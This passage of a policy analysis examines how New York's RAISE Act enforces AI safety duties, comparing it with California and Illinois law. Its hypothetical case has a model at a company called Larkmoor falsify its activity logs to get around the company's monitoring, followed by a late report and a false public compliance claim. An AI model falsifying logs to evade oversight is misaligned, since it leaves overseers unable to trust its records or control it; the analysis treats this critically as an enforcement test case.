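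A company can also break one of the office's rules without facing a penalty. The New York State Senate's copy of section 1429 gives the office power to make rules but sets no penalty for breaking them. If a rule required developers to send in their frameworks, a company that refused would probably be failing to transmit a document required "under this article", and the Attorney General could sue. But if a rule required developers to preserve a model's activity logs for two years after an incident, a company that deleted its logs would break the rule without failing to publish, transmit or report anything. Section 1427 would not apply unless the company's own framework also promised to keep the logs.

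The office can partly avoid this problem when it drafts its rules. Besides requiring companies to keep logs, it could require each one to send a signed statement, thirty days after an incident, confirming that it still has them. A company that didn't send the statement would then have failed to file a required document. This is a clumsy way to regulate, but it would work under the Act's current text.

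A developer that opts into a federal reporting standard with a stricter deadline than New York's takes on a legal risk. If the office accepted a federal standard with a 48-hour deadline and a developer that had chosen to follow it reported an incident after 60 hours, the developer would have violated the Act, even though 60 hours is within New York's own limit. The Attorney General could probably sue, because section 1422 itself makes the failure a violation. The developer would argue that it had reported in time under the state's ordinary rule.

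Violations of the 24-hour duty to disclose imminent danger are hard to detect, and the penalty for them is also in doubt. The developer chooses which authority to tell, and that authority does not have to inform the office or the Attorney General. If a developer should have told the police but didn't, the police would not know. The later 72-hour report does not have to mention whether the developer warned anyone. The office could fix this by adding a question about it to its incident form.

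### A late report and a public claim

In March 2028, Larkmoor is a large frontier developer. In its framework, it promises to suspend any model within 24 hours of finding that the model is evading the company's monitoring. Its model's deception qualifies as a critical safety incident because it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

| Date | Event | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 3 March | A model falsifies its activity logs to get around Larkmoor's controls | Nobody |
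| Monday 6 March, 09:00 | Engineers find strong evidence of the deception | Larkmoor's staff |
| Thursday 9 March, 09:00 | The 72-hour deadline passes | Larkmoor's staff |
| Monday 13 March | Larkmoor announces that it follows its framework "in full" | The public sees the claim, but only staff know it is false |
| Friday 17 March | Larkmoor suspends the model | Larkmoor's staff |
| Monday 20 March | Larkmoor reports the incident | The office |

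The report is eleven days late, but the office may not realise it. Larkmoor has to give the date of the incident, 3 March, but not the date it discovered the deception. If its engineers had discovered it on 18 March, a report on 20 March would have been on time. The office can ask for the discovery date, but the Act does not expressly require Larkmoor to give it.

The report does not have to mention the framework either. A careful official would look it up on Larkmoor's website, notice the promise to suspend the model and ask whether the company kept it, and might also find the announcement of 13 March. An official who only checked that the form was complete would miss the promise and the announcement.

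The office then decides whether to refer the report. If it does, the Attorney General can demand Larkmoor's internal messages, which show what the engineers knew on 6 March. She could sue over the late report, the broken promise and the misleading announcement. The maximum penalty is $7 million on the likelier reading of section 1427. Larkmoor's best defence on the announcement is that its author honestly and reasonably believed it, which would be hard to argue if the author hadn't asked the safety team. The office cannot fine Larkmoor for any of the three violations.

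If the office doesn't share the report with the Attorney General, she has the framework and the announcement but no reason to doubt either. An engineer's tip could give her a full account of the incident, possibly before the office had heard anything. Without a tip, the incident would probably appear anonymously in the office's annual report in 2029. The office's decision not to refer an incident can therefore determine whether anyone sues, even though the law gives that choice to the Attorney General.

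Larkmoor's report is eleven days late in New York, but California's officials would consider it on time. California allows fifteen days from the discovery on 6 March, so the report is due there on 21 March, one day after Larkmoor filed it.

### California and Illinois

California also separates receiving reports from suing. Developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, and only the state's Attorney General can recover penalties. That office does not register developers, charge them for its costs or fine them. New York's office therefore has more duties and better information about which developers exist.

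The statutory link between the two California bodies is looser. SB 53 lets them pass incident reports to other parts of government, but it does not require the emergency office to consider sending them to the Attorney General in particular. New York's "shall consider" wording is a small improvement.

California's arrangement is much better for employees. The Paypers lists whistleblower protections among SB 53's main requirements, and the law protects staff responsible for safety when they take certain concerns to the Attorney General. SB 53 therefore gives California's Attorney General a source of inside information. In New York, James has had to create her own source with a press alert and a portal, and to rely on employment law to protect the people who use it.

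In Illinois, SB 315 adds a required independent auditor, who can look for the failures that New York's authorities find hardest to see. An auditor who compared Larkmoor's framework with its records should notice that the company had promised to suspend a model within 24 hours but had taken eleven days.

A company that chooses and pays its auditor may choose a lenient one, and a yearly audit could find a problem many months after the danger had passed. Audits also add cost, but they would reduce New York's dependence on tips. New York may get some of that benefit without passing a law, because a company that operates in both states will probably use one framework for both. An Illinois audit that found the company had not followed its framework could be strong evidence for James, and her subpoena powers give her a reasonable chance of obtaining the audit.

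### Whether to keep expertise and prosecution apart

The usual argument for separating oversight from enforcement is that developers will be more candid with an office that cannot sue them. The office's duty to consider referring cases to the Attorney General weakens this argument only partly, because a company may reasonably expect the office to refer bad conduct but not honest accidents.

Separating oversight from enforcement also protects the law from neglect by one official. If a future governor let the office become inactive, the Attorney General could still sue based on published documents and tips. The office could still collect reports and make disclosure rules under an Attorney General with no interest in AI, although nobody would punish companies for ignoring most of those rules.

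Before the amendments, Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected to the "significant authority" the bill gave the state's executive agencies. The amended Act partly addresses this concern about concentrated power by giving one body the power to write new disclosure rules and another the power to sue for the main penalties. But it also created a second agency with powers over AI developers, so critics of executive power may see little improvement.

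The objection to the split is mainly that the Attorney General may learn of an incident too late to preserve evidence. New York insisted on a 72-hour deadline so that the state would learn of incidents quickly, but set no deadline for telling the Attorney General, who can act on violations. A delay of a few weeks would matter little to a lawsuit that takes a year, but in that time the company could delete messages and logs on its normal schedule. Mondaq notes that a company may have to preserve documents once it reasonably anticipates an investigation or a lawsuit. The Attorney General cannot send a letter making this clear until she knows about the incident.

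The split also means that the state has to pay for two sets of people who can judge incident reports. Few people can do this work, and AI companies pay them well.

On balance the separation is defensible, but the office has too much discretion over simple failures. Its staff are the right people to decide whether to refer a candid account of a difficult technical accident to the Attorney General. But they should automatically tell her when a company files eleven days late or skips its quarterly summary. This would not discourage candour, because a company can meet its deadlines without being less frank. The two offices could agree to this in a short letter before 1 January, without new legislation. They could also agree that her staff will tell the office about any tip that suggests a continuing danger.
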